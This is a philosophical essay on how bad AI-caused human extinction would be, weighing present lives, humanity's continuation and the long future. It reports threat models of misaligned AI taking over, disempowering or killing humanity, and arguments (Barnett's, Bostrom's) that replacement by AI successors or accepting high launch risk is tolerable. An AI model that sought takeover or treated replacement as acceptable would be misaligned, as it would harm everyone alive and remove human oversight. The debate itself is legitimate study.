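Many of these numbers cover more than the risk of death. The 2023 survey question and Carlsmith's 7.9% both include permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. A researcher who answered 5% might think that four-fifths of that risk is of people losing control of the world while staying alive. Her estimate of the risk of death would then be 1%.

Existential risk estimates can also be too low for this purpose, because they leave out AI disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people without threatening humanity's future. Someone worried about her own death has reason to include those. Smaller disasters look even more likely. The institute's median expert estimated a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

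Answers also depend on who is asked. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's mean estimate before the speakers began was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend a talk on AI risk are an unusual group, and they were asked more than two years after the researchers, in slightly different words. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a deeper division among 111 AI experts, between those who saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off and those who saw it as an agent that will try to preserve itself. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted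 replied, so the percentages are rough.

The calculation also compares measured death rates with a guess at the probability of extinction from AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes how John Graunt used London parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his figure, but nobody has records of past AI extinctions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls such forecasts highly misleading, since a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Even Yudkowsky dislikes them, and *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes his suggestion that people instead state the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

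These are good reasons to distrust any particular figure, but they don't show that the risk is small. Suppose the 30-year-old can't decide whether her risk from AI is 0.4%, 4% or 40%, and gives each the same weight. In deciding what to do, she should use the average, about 15%. Wide uncertainty can therefore raise the figure she should act on. The result depends heavily on whether 40% deserves a third of the weight, which she can't determine from a life table.

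### Dying alone and dying with everyone else

A 4% risk of dying from heart disease and a 4% risk of human extinction look identical in a mortality table, and across the whole population they give the same expected number of deaths, but the possible outcomes are very different. If each of the 8.2 billion people alive had an independent 4% chance of dying, about 328 million would almost certainly die and the rest would live. If everyone shared a single 4% risk, there would be a 96% chance that nobody died and a 4% chance that everybody did.

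Because the risk is shared, each person can also do little to reduce it for herself. She can lower her risk of dying early by quitting smoking, but no similar change of habit would protect her from a superintelligence. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that donating $10,000 reduces the risk by one in ten billion, which is worth about a sixth of a second of life to a donor with 50 years left. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist conceded that self-interest probably doesn't justify working on the problem, much as it doesn't justify working on climate change. The personal calculation can show how large the danger is, but the reason to act on it has to include other people's lives.

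Those other lives are also why most people would find the shared risk worse. A mother who dies of heart disease at 45 can hope that her children will grow up, whereas extinction kills the children too. Part of this difference is the additional deaths, which the total already counts. Counting grief would make extinction seem less bad by comparison, because it leaves no survivors to mourn.

The total doesn't count people's interest in what continues after they die. A cancer researcher can accept that she won't live to see a cure if she expects her colleagues to find one. According to Häggström, Bostrom's calculation for people now alive treats their concern for one another as mostly cancelling out, because it is mostly mutual. He objects that he also cares about future generations, whom the calculation leaves out. Someone who shares that concern would lose more by dying in an extinction than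 by dying while humanity survived, even if she had no children and put no value on 10^16 possible lives.

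## Concern for descendants and for humanity's continuation

Many people think the end of humanity would be terrible even though they give no weight to 10^16 possible lives. They have to explain why extinction would be bad beyond the deaths it caused. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference from extinction is that other people will outlive them.

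Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives five moral foundations for protecting humanity from existential risk. Two of them, humanity's potential future and the people alive today, correspond to the long-future and present-person cases. The other three are humanity's past, since people today may have obligations to their predecessors; civilisational virtues such as patience and prudence; and cosmic significance, since humans may be the only beings in the universe who can understand it or act on moral reasons. Other philosophers appeal to shared projects or to the value of humanity itself, and most parents would first cite concern for their children.

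Some of these reasons depend on future people existing, but not on existence being a benefit to them. A member of a village football club may hope that it lasts another century. The club will need new players to do so, but the member isn't hoping for the sake of children not yet conceived. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry, and so sees no duty to create happy people, can share this hope.

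### Children and grandchildren

In the present-person case, a six-year-old boy counts as only one of 8.2 billion people, but he matters far more than that to his mother. She can want him to live to 70, which he would reach in 2090, without having a theory about future generations.

Grandchildren are a harder case because many of them don't exist yet. Preventing someone's birth is different from killing them, and an AI catastrophe could do both. Suppose it kills everyone in 2046. At 132 million births a year, roughly 2.6 billion of the dead would be people born after today. They would have had parents and plans of their own, and anyone can object to their deaths without thinking it was good to create them. Grandchildren who would have been born in 2050 would never exist. Their absence would be a loss to a daughter who wanted children, but it would be a loss to the grandchildren themselves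 only if a happy life benefits the person who lives it.

Love of one's family explains little of why extinction seems especially bad. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, observes that the sudden death of everyone we love would horrify us even if the rest of the world survived. People without children can also find the end of humanity terrible.

### Projects that need successors

Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. His argument, developed in lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), begins with a doomsday scenario in which you live a normal lifespan, but a giant asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after you die.

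Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to this and predicts profound dismay, although the collision wouldn't shorten their lives and they would never experience it. He doubts that many would weigh up the consequences, even though the destruction would end torture and oppression as well as love and friendship. Part of his explanation for the dismay is that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last.

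Some projects would also lose their point. Scheffler's main example is the search for a cure for cancer. The cure may be a long way off, so an early end to humanity makes it less likely that anyone will find it. Even a cure found tomorrow would help patients for only a short time. Much political activism, building and environmental protection could lose its point for at least one of these reasons.

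The doomsday scenario also kills friends and relatives, which makes it hard to tell whether people are reacting to those deaths or to the end of humanity. Scheffler's other scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, avoids this problem because everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair" in this scenario, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Death and the Afterlife*. In the novel, the characters lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex and nature, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

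Scheffler concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes him as explaining that the imminent end of humanity would do more than our own deaths to undermine our ability to care about other things. People know they will die, but still carry on with their research, politics and families.

The argument doesn't require existence to be a benefit. A cancer researcher can want patients in 2080 to have a cure without thinking it good to create patients so that there will be someone to cure.

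The argument's weak point is its psychological prediction. Scheffler concedes that guesses about how people would react are unreliable and impossible to verify, and James's novel isn't evidence. Some people might find that music, friendship and looking after one another still gave them enough to live for, even if they deeply regretted that nobody would follow them. The prediction also seems irrelevant to an extinction that arrives without warning, because nobody would have time to despair. Scheffler answers that people would be distressed because the loss matters, so it must matter apart from their distress. This is a good answer, but it means the argument rests on the importance of what would be lost, and the predicted despair is only evidence of that importance.

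### Humanity as something valuable in itself

Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) compares two reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, or has "final value", and the appropriate response to that value is to sustain humanity. People protect a great painting or an ancient forest for a similar reason. They want it to survive, but they don't think a million copies would make the world a million times better.

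Frick thinks more matters than the survival of the biological species. He imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next is born. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but without history, traditions or any relationship between parents and children, much of what seems valuable about humanity would be gone.

On this view, people need to exist in 2300 so that humanity continues, whether or not existing makes them better off. The obvious objection is that humanity may have no value beyond that of individual lives. But someone who feels a loss when the last speaker of a language dies, even though every member of the community lives on comfortably in another language, already accepts that something shared can be worth preserving. It is much less clear how many lives such a thing is worth.

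Ord's appeal to cosmic significance fits well here. If humans are the only intelligent life in the universe, which nobody knows, their extinction would destroy the only example of something valuable. His appeal to civilisational virtues relies more on the other reasons than it seems to. A species that gambles with its own survival may be reckless even if it survives, but only if its survival is worth something, and one of the other reasons is needed to show why it is.

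### Debts to the past

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction could wrong people who are already dead. Earlier generations gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

Kaczmarek and Beard support this with the case of Michael, who gives part of his liver to Jeff, a desperately ill stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years as a result. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard argue more generally that when someone goes beyond her duty and makes a great sacrifice so that others can achieve a greater good, those others wrong her if they fail to promote it.

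The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replies that nobody can betray a trust they never agreed to. Suppose a man gives his neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will spend it on their children's education, and they renovate their kitchen instead. She sees no betrayal. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard maintain that the neighbours do betray the man's trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen could be too much to ask of them.

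She also asks who benefits if humanity continues. If future people do, the argument seems to depend on the disputed claim that existence is a benefit. Kaczmarek and Beard accept this claim but limit its role. They hold that a good life can be good for the person who lives it without anyone having a duty to create that person, and that the duty to continue humanity is owed to the people who made the sacrifices. On this argument, future people benefit but have no claim of their own.

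The argument is less convincing for the far future than for the next few generations. A soldier who died in 1944 may have hoped that his children would live in freedom, and many such soldiers' children did. It isn't obvious that his sacrifice would be wasted if humanity ended in the year 50,000. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that sacrifices can always become more worthwhile. That may be true, but someone who has received most of what a benefactor hoped to give has surely not wronged the benefactor as badly as Jeff wronged Michael.

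### Unfinished work

A person can also regret humanity's early end without owing anything to the dead. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction would be a shame because humanity has begun long endeavours that it hasn't completed. His main example is science, which can move closer to its goal of systematically understanding nature. He assumes that art has no such goal, so continuing to make it may be valuable but wouldn't bring it closer to completion.

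Knutzen's view differs from Scheffler's because Knutzen thinks that reaching certain goals has a value of its own, beyond preserving what people already value. If preservation were the only aim, a culture that never changed again would be good enough. He argues that discovering a single theory of all physical forces would be meaningful even if it made nobody better off.

Knutzen raises a difficult objection to his own view. Suppose people across the world formed a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, but nobody ever saw the pattern and the participants got nothing out of it. This would be pointless, and perhaps a long sequence of scientific achievements that did nobody any good would be too. He answers that science is different because people can take part in it, care about it and find meaning in it. This helps, but it also makes the value of science depend more on what it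 does for people's lives. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that if a meaningful history works like a meaningful life, it gives us reasons to prevent extinction that are substantially different from the ones Knutzen describes.

An AI system that killed everyone might go on to complete physics. Knutzen describes scientific progress as work that future *human beings* carry forward, so the AI's success wouldn't count as humanity finishing its work. It might still be some consolation to a person who only wanted somebody to know the answer.

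### Complaints from the living

Finneron-Burns bases her account of why extinction would be wrong on contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle only because of what it would do to somebody in particular. She considers four things that might make extinction wrong. It would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. On this view, only the harms to existing people count, because people who are never born cannot object and no individual has a complaint about the loss of civilisation as such.

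An AI company that killed everyone would therefore do something terribly wrong, for much the same reasons as in the present-person case. The despair Scheffler predicts would also count, as a psychological harm to people who saw the end coming. But this account only covers when people act wrongly. Extinction caused by an asteroid that nobody could have stopped would be terrible, even though it would wrong no one. Finneron-Burns can consistently regret the end of civilisation while denying that it makes extinction a greater wrong.

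### How much worse than near-extinction

Let *N* be the number of people alive, *f* the share of them killed in a near-extinction, and *V* the badness of humanity's ending apart from the deaths, measured as an equivalent number of deaths. A near-extinction costs *fN*. Going on to full extinction costs another (1 − *f*)*N* + *V*. Extinction is uniquely bad, in the sense that this further step is worse than the near-extinction itself, if

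*V* > (2*f* − 1)*N*.

If the near-extinction kills half of 8.2 billion people, any positive *V* is enough. If it kills 80%, *V* has to exceed about 4.9 billion deaths, and if it kills 99%, about 8 billion. Anyone who thinks humanity's continuation matters at least as much as the lives of everyone alive today will therefore judge extinction uniquely bad compared with any near-extinction, even without assuming 10^16 future people.

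Whether *V* is that large is a matter of judgment. On Finneron-Burns's account, it is close to zero, apart from any extra trauma. Love of one's own family adds little once most families have already lost people. Frick's and Scheffler's reasons could support a very high figure but don't imply a particular one, and Knutzen leaves open how much weight his own reason has. A near-extinction would also do some of the same damage by closing laboratories and breaking up traditions, which makes the first step worse and raises the threshold.

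### A voluntary end, a near threat and a distant one

If everyone freely decided to have no more children, and the last generation lived out its life in comfort, humanity would go extinct without violence. This case shows which reasons for thinking extinction is bad depend on violence. The table compares it with cases in which an AI system kills everyone in five years or in 200.

| Reason | Everyone freely stops having children | AI kills everyone in five years | AI kills everyone in 200 years |
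|---|---|---|---|
| Love of one's own family | Little or no force | Very strong | Weak |
| Projects that need successors | Strong if people still care about them | Strong | Strong for long-term projects |
| Humanity's own value | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Debts to the past | Strong | Strong | Weaker if more of the benefits have arrived |
| Unfinished work | Strong while important work remains | Strong | Strong while important work remains |
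| Complaints from individuals | None unless it causes distress | Very strong | Very strong, from the people alive then |

Kaczmarek and Beard had a unanimous decision to let humanity end in mind when they wrote their original article. They think the consent of everyone alive doesn't settle whether this would be acceptable, because the dead never consented. Voluntary extinction is harder for Scheffler's argument to address, because he claims to describe only his own attitudes and those of people who share them, and a generation that happily chose to be the last might not share them. Frick can still say that such a generation would be letting something precious disappear. Even so, only an extremely strong duty could require people to have children they didn't want.

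In Scheffler's infertility scenario, everyone lives a normal lifespan, so the loss of successors stands out. A misaligned AI five years from now, in 2031, would kill the cancer researcher as well as everyone who could continue her work. She would still lose her successors, but the 8.2 billion deaths would already be an overwhelming reason to prevent the catastrophe. Concern for humanity's continuation makes more practical difference when the danger is 200 years away, because nobody now alive would die in the catastrophe but the future of science and of humanity would still be at stake.

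### Why the concern has a limit

In the long-future case, extinction is twice as bad if twice as many future lives are possible. The reasons in this section do not grow with that number, because there is only one humanity to preserve, earlier generations made a fixed number of sacrifices, and the people who care about a project have a limited amount of concern to give it.

Suppose someone sets *V* at 8.2 billion deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 8,200 lives for the people alive today and another 8,200 for humanity's continuation, or 16,400 in total. If she instead counted 10^16 future lives, the same reduction would be worth ten billion lives. Raising the estimate to 10^52 future lives would multiply the ten billion by 10^36 but leave the 16,400 unchanged. A person with this limited concern has strong reason to prevent a 1% chance of extinction but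 little reason to worry about a one-in-a-trillion chance.

Concern for descendants can also have a limit if it fades quickly enough. If the present generation counts for 1, the next for a half, the one after for a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds 2, however long humanity lasts, as long as the generations stay the same size. But one person's descendants can grow in number with each generation. If everyone has two children, a person has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so halving her concern for each person at every step gives every generation the same total weight. Her overall concern stays limited only if it fades faster than her family grows. For most people it surely does, since few think about their great-great-grandchildren at all.

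The limit is clearest in Knutzen's account, because a project that can be finished has a limited amount left to achieve. He accepts the awkward consequence that his argument would give no reason to regret extinction once all such work was complete. He also points out that Scheffler's kind of value has no natural end, since people can go on preserving what they love indefinitely. But someone can want a tradition to last indefinitely without caring a million times more about a million-year future than about a one-year future. Kaczmarek and Beard instead limit what people have to give up. Past sacrifices may become ever more worthwhile, but nobody has to accept a greater sacrifice than their benefactor did.

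These reasons might conflict with concern for everyone's wellbeing. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, while impartial reasons will probably end up favouring extinction. If he is right, our descendants may one day have to choose between the projects they love and an impartial duty to end humanity.

Longtermists will object that a limited concern gives us little reason to prefer a humanity that lasts a billion years to one that lasts 10,000. Once most of today's projects have succeeded or been forgotten, the remaining time adds very little, even if it contains nearly all the people who will ever live. This objection is serious for anyone who thinks those people's happiness is a reason to bring them into existence, but anyone who doesn't think so can accept it as a description of the view.

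## Which outcomes each view ranks as worst

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater than the difference between the two wars, and Schubert and colleagues later found that most members of the public judged a similar comparison that way. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. He reasoned that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction could prevent nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

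A catastrophe that kills 80% of people causes about 6.56 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 20% adds about 1.64 billion. If only these deaths count, the first step is four times as bad as the second. If the second step also prevents 10^16 future lives, and these count equally, it is more than a million times as bad as the first.

Far fewer future lives would be enough to change the order. The second step becomes the worse one once it prevents more than 4.92 billion of them, the same threshold that the value of humanity's continuation had to pass. At today's 132 million births a year, reaching it takes about 37 years, or 61 years for the higher threshold in Parfit's 99% war. Because the threshold is in expected lives, a one-in-two-million chance of 10^16 future lives would also pass it. A person who regards a life that never begins as a loss can therefore find extinction uniquely bad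 by considering only the people who would be born by the mid-2060s, with no opinion about space settlement or the next billion years.

Parfit pointed out that two different groups could agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, which another billion years could increase enormously. Others see little value in the mere sum and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", namely science, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements in these areas still lie ahead. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Fulfilling such hopes would take some more centuries of civilisation but would not require 10^16 people.

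### When the survivors do not recover

The figure of 37 years assumes that births return to 132 million a year immediately after the catastrophe. A fifth of today's population could hardly have that many children. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the deaths of billions and the collapse of civilisation are not extinction if some humans survive, but survival doesn't guarantee that the population will recover.

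Let *N* be the number of people alive, *F* the number of future births without any catastrophe, and *r* the share of those births that still happen after a near-extinction. The 80% catastrophe costs 0.8*N* + (1 − *r*)*F*, because it also prevents some births. Killing the survivors costs another 0.2*N* + *rF*. The second step is worse if

(2*r* − 1)*F* > 0.6*N*.

The right-hand side is still 4.92 billion. But if *r* is a half or less, the left-hand side is never positive, and no future is large enough to make extinction uniquely bad.

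The next table shows how far ahead someone has to count births before the second step becomes the worse one.

| What happens after the 80% catastrophe | Years of births to count |
|---|---|
| Births return at once to 132 million a year | 37 |
| The population regrows at 2.28% a year | About 60 |
| The population regrows at 0.83% a year | About 235 |
| The population stays at a fifth of what it would have been | No number is enough |

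The growth rates, a record 2.28% in 1963 and a projected 0.83% for 2026, come from Statistics Times' *World population*. The calculation assumes that regrowth stops at 8.2 billion and that births would have stayed at 132 million a year without the catastrophe. It also assumes that deaths per person stay at their 2024 rate. About 62.4 million people died that year, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024).

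Fast regrowth would require people to have many more children than they do now. The United Nations puts the average at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), the world's population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092 and then decline. Survivors who kept today's preferences about family size might never come close to replacing the dead.

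The population might even fall further below the level it would have reached without the catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, put standard values into the model in which higher wages discourage survivors from having children. They found that any catastrophe that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the long-run population by an even larger percentage. They warn against reading much into this result, which depends heavily on the model. But Parfit's ranking is overturned even if killing 80% of people just leaves the population permanently 80% smaller. Out of 10^16 future lives, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead would eliminate 8 × 10^15, and the step from there to extinction would eliminate the other 2 × 10^15. Present deaths have the same four-to-one ratio, so a longtermist would have to agree with someone who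 counts only the living that the first step is worse.

In a summary of the same research, Alexandrie writes that the case for giving priority to extinction requires the population to recover at least partly after a near-extinction. Parfit's ranking requires a fuller recovery. Suppose a near-extinction kills 80% of people alive today and the population later recovers to 40% of what it would have been. The near-extinction then destroys 60% of the future. Extinction kills everyone and destroys the whole future, so it does more long-run damage for each present life lost. But Parfit's ranking also requires the step from near-extinction to extinction to be the greater loss, and here that step destroys only the remaining 40% of the future.

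People who care about Sidgwick's ideal goods have less reason to worry about a permanently smaller population. The world had fewer than two billion people in 1900, as Ritchie and Mathieu note, and science was advancing rapidly. A permanent population of 1.64 billion could presumably also make rapid progress once it had rebuilt its universities, though Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that a smaller population may innovate more slowly. Someone who wants humanity to understand the universe can therefore agree with Parfit about extinction even if most of the lost births never return.

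### Six outcomes compared

The following table scores six outcomes by how much is lost compared with a future in which advanced AI arrives soon and goes well. A score of 0 means no loss, and 10 is the loss if an AI system kills everyone and leaves no successors.

The middle column uses the earlier example of someone who gives humanity's continuation as much weight as all 8.2 billion present lives. Half of each score therefore comes from harm to people alive now and half from damage to what they hope will continue. The last column assumes the total view and at least 10^16 future lives. The near-extinction scores are calculated, but several of the others are rough judgements.

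| Outcome | People alive today | Descendants and humanity's continuation | Long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% of people and the survivors recover | 8 | 4 | Almost 0 |
| An AI system kills everyone and leaves no successors | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone becomes infertile, without violence | 1 to 3 | About 6 | Almost 10 |
| Humans permanently lose control to AI but live comfortably | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
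| An AI system kills everyone and a flourishing AI civilisation follows | 10 | 8 to 10 | Almost 0, or a gain |
| Advanced AI arrives a century late | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 | Almost 0 |

The first and third rows show the sharpest reversal. Someone who counts only people alive today would much rather have universal infertility than an 80% catastrophe, because nobody would die early. Infertility would still harm people who wanted children, and the last generation would grow old with no younger doctors or nurses to look after them. If lost future lives count too, infertility is almost as bad as murdering everyone, since 8.2 billion deaths add almost nothing to a loss of 10^16 lives. A longtermist can reply that mass murder is a much greater *wrong* than accidental infertility, even if the outcomes are about equally bad. This answers the charge that longtermists are indifferent to murder, but it also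 implies that morality depends on more than the number of lives lost.

The middle column treats near-extinction and infertility as closer to equally bad. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of one's own death discourages planning for the future, but having children can at least partly offset this effect. Nothing offsets the effect of extinction risk in the same way. A catastrophe that killed 80% of people would leave many people without children or grandchildren of their own, but some people's children would survive.

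Permanent loss of control produces the widest range in the last column. Forethought gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that takes over and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans conserve giant pandas, but creates a future of almost no value. The size of the loss depends on which estimate of the future one uses. An AI system that kept a billion people comfortable on Earth for a billion years would preserve all 10^16 lives in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, but lose the far larger populations that might have lived in space. Including space settlement in the estimate can therefore raise the score from near 0 to near 10.

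People alive today might hardly notice the loss. They could live longer and more comfortably than they do now, although many would resent having no say in how the world was run. Someone who cares about humanity's continuation would find this outcome harder to judge. Families, languages and football clubs would survive, but it is doubtful whether science would still be a human project if AI systems did all of it and decided which results to share.

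A century's delay in advanced AI would mostly harm people alive today. If the AI would have cured ageing, nearly everyone alive today would die without the cure. If it would have done little for health, they would lose much less. Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate that each year's delay in settling other galaxies puts a further 2 × 10^-8 per cent of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. The long-future score is almost 0 because a century's delay would lose only one part in 50 million.

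### Whether AI successors would make up for the loss

The fifth row assumes that the AI civilisation flourishes. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) thinks something like this is the likely result if AI destroys humanity, and argues that the long-future case against AI therefore fails.

1. Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* makes extinction overwhelmingly important because extinction would prevent an enormous future civilisation.
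2. That fits an asteroid, which might leave no intelligent life on Earth to build one.
3. AI systems able to destroy humanity would probably survive it, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space.
4. The potential of intelligence from Earth would therefore remain, with AI in humanity's place.
5. So an AI takeover would be an "absolute disaster" for the eight billion people alive, but not an astronomical loss.

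Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". If he is right, people should weigh the danger against what AI could do for the living. He would accept a year's delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one. Both choices make sense if only present lives count. Lowering the risk by ten points saves an expected 820 million lives and lowering it by one point saves 82 million, while about 62 million people die each year, or 620 million in a decade.

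The total view normally gives the strongest reasons to fear extinction, but it also makes replacement by happy AI systems look like a small loss. If the successors were happier or more numerous than humans would have been, the total view could even count killing everyone as an improvement. A person-affecting view avoids this conclusion because the successors' happiness does nothing for the people they killed.

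One reply is that the successors' lives might have no value. An AI civilisation could build cities and telescopes without anyone in it being conscious, a possibility Bostrom has called a "Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this reply wrongly assumes that biological brains have a special quality that computers can't reproduce. But the reply requires only a real chance that these particular systems would lack experiences, which nobody knows how to rule out.

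Even conscious successors might live badly or want worthless things. In the comments on Barnett's post, Dylan Richardson suggests that AI minds might have only brief bursts of experience, or suffer agony that stops when they receive approval. Charlie Guthmann adds that his values don't disappear when he dies, so he would still prefer that 10^23 future beings not be tortured. He also doubts that a system that had just killed everyone would use its resources to create much wellbeing. His doubt seems reasonable, since a system that took over the world to complete some narrow task might create no happy minds, because they wouldn't help with the task.

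Forethought gives reasons to doubt that an immortal human dictator would eventually discover what is good and pursue it. These reasons apply just as well to very intelligent AI successors, whose defenders might hope they would do so. The dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so that his aims never change. He could also have sincere but mistaken ideals and fill the universe with temples to his god. Such a future would still count as an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom's definition, which Forethought quotes, concerns the potential for *desirable* development.

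These doubts matter even to someone who is unsure of them. Suppose someone gives the successors' civilisation a 40% chance of having no value, a 40% chance of having a tenth of the value of a human one, and a 20% chance of being equally good. Its expected value is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 24% of the human future's. An AI takeover then scores 7.6 in the last column, which is still an astronomical loss.

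Human extinction might also leave no successors. Toby Tremlett points out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could run power stations and factories by themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the machines would soon stop too. In that case, Barnett's comparison with an asteroid would fail and Bostrom's original argument would apply in full.

Another commenter, Denkenberger, objects that the two futures are very unlikely to have exactly the same value. With 10^23 lives at stake, a difference of one part in 12 trillion would matter as much as the deaths of everyone now alive. Barnett answers that preventing a takeover today might only postpone it. Humans would keep control for perhaps a few more centuries, and the far future would still belong to AI. This argument is better than the one about replacement because it doesn't require the successors to be good.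 If their civilisation is coming regardless, its faults don't count against letting it come sooner.

Denkenberger agrees that humans will probably lose control eventually, but he thinks Barnett's answer works only if this is certain. If keeping control permanently would add value equal to 10^23 good lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so would have an expected gain of 10^14 lives. Anyone who distrusts tiny probabilities of vast value can dismiss that figure, but a 10% chance would be much harder to dismiss. Barnett also argues that people can't predict the far future confidently, so he can't easily put the chance of lasting human control near zero.

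## How much AI risk is acceptable if only people now alive count

Someone who counts only people alive today has to weigh the risk that an AI catastrophe could kill them against the longer lives that successful AI might give them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses a series of models to ask how high a risk of universal death would be worth accepting for longer lives, and how long people should wait for that risk to fall. He deliberately leaves out future generations and warns that the results do not support any particular policy by themselves.

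### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence is like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. Some writers compare building it to Russian roulette, but a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, and the patient is not. Without the operation, he might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal attack that adds up over time. The operation could kill him, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. He might improve his chances by waiting for a more skilful surgeon. Ageing puts everyone in a similar position, so Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and observes that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence.

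The comparison fits an 85-year-old better than a six-year-old, who could wait through decades of safety research and still be young enough to benefit. It also assumes that no gentler treatment will become available.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

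(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula uses yearly death rates, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and weights for the quality of life, *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Bostrom contrasts the 1,400-year case with one in which people gain only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself remains incurable. The table gives the highest risk at which launching still increases quality-adjusted life expectancy.

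| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Most of the difference between 97% and 33% comes from the assumption about life extension. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill people in their twenties. But the treatments would have to exist, work and reach everybody. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise left life expectancy at 40, the average would be 176 years and the acceptable risk limit would be 77%. With a 1% chance the limit would be 25%, and with a 0.1% chance about 3%. The argument therefore still supports taking large risks if life extension is unlikely, but not if it is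 nearly impossible.

If a tenth of the population got the treatment for certain, the average would again be 176 years, but the other nine-tenths would bear the full risk and gain nothing.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would change the answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The estimate matters because a 50% chance of reaching 1,400 years without superintelligence would raise life expectancy without it to 720 years and cut the limit on acceptable risk from 97% to 49%. Bostrom has replied that progress against ageing has been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed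 it up.

The formula also leaves out outcomes worse than immediate death. A dictator in control of a superintelligence could keep people alive in misery for centuries. If 1,400 years of misery are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of probability assigned to that outcome cancels the expected benefit of a percentage point of probability of success.

### Gambles that kill most people

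In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain. With today's population, the second outcome would kill about 7.95 billion people, and the remaining 246 million would each live 1,400 years. The average for everyone alive at the start would be 42 years, two more than if nobody launched.

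Hardly anyone would accept this exchange, and critics take that as proof that life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximise. They add that the gamble is worse than the certain killing for anyone who cares even slightly about what happens afterwards, because the killing would leave 246 million survivors who could have children and continue civilisation.

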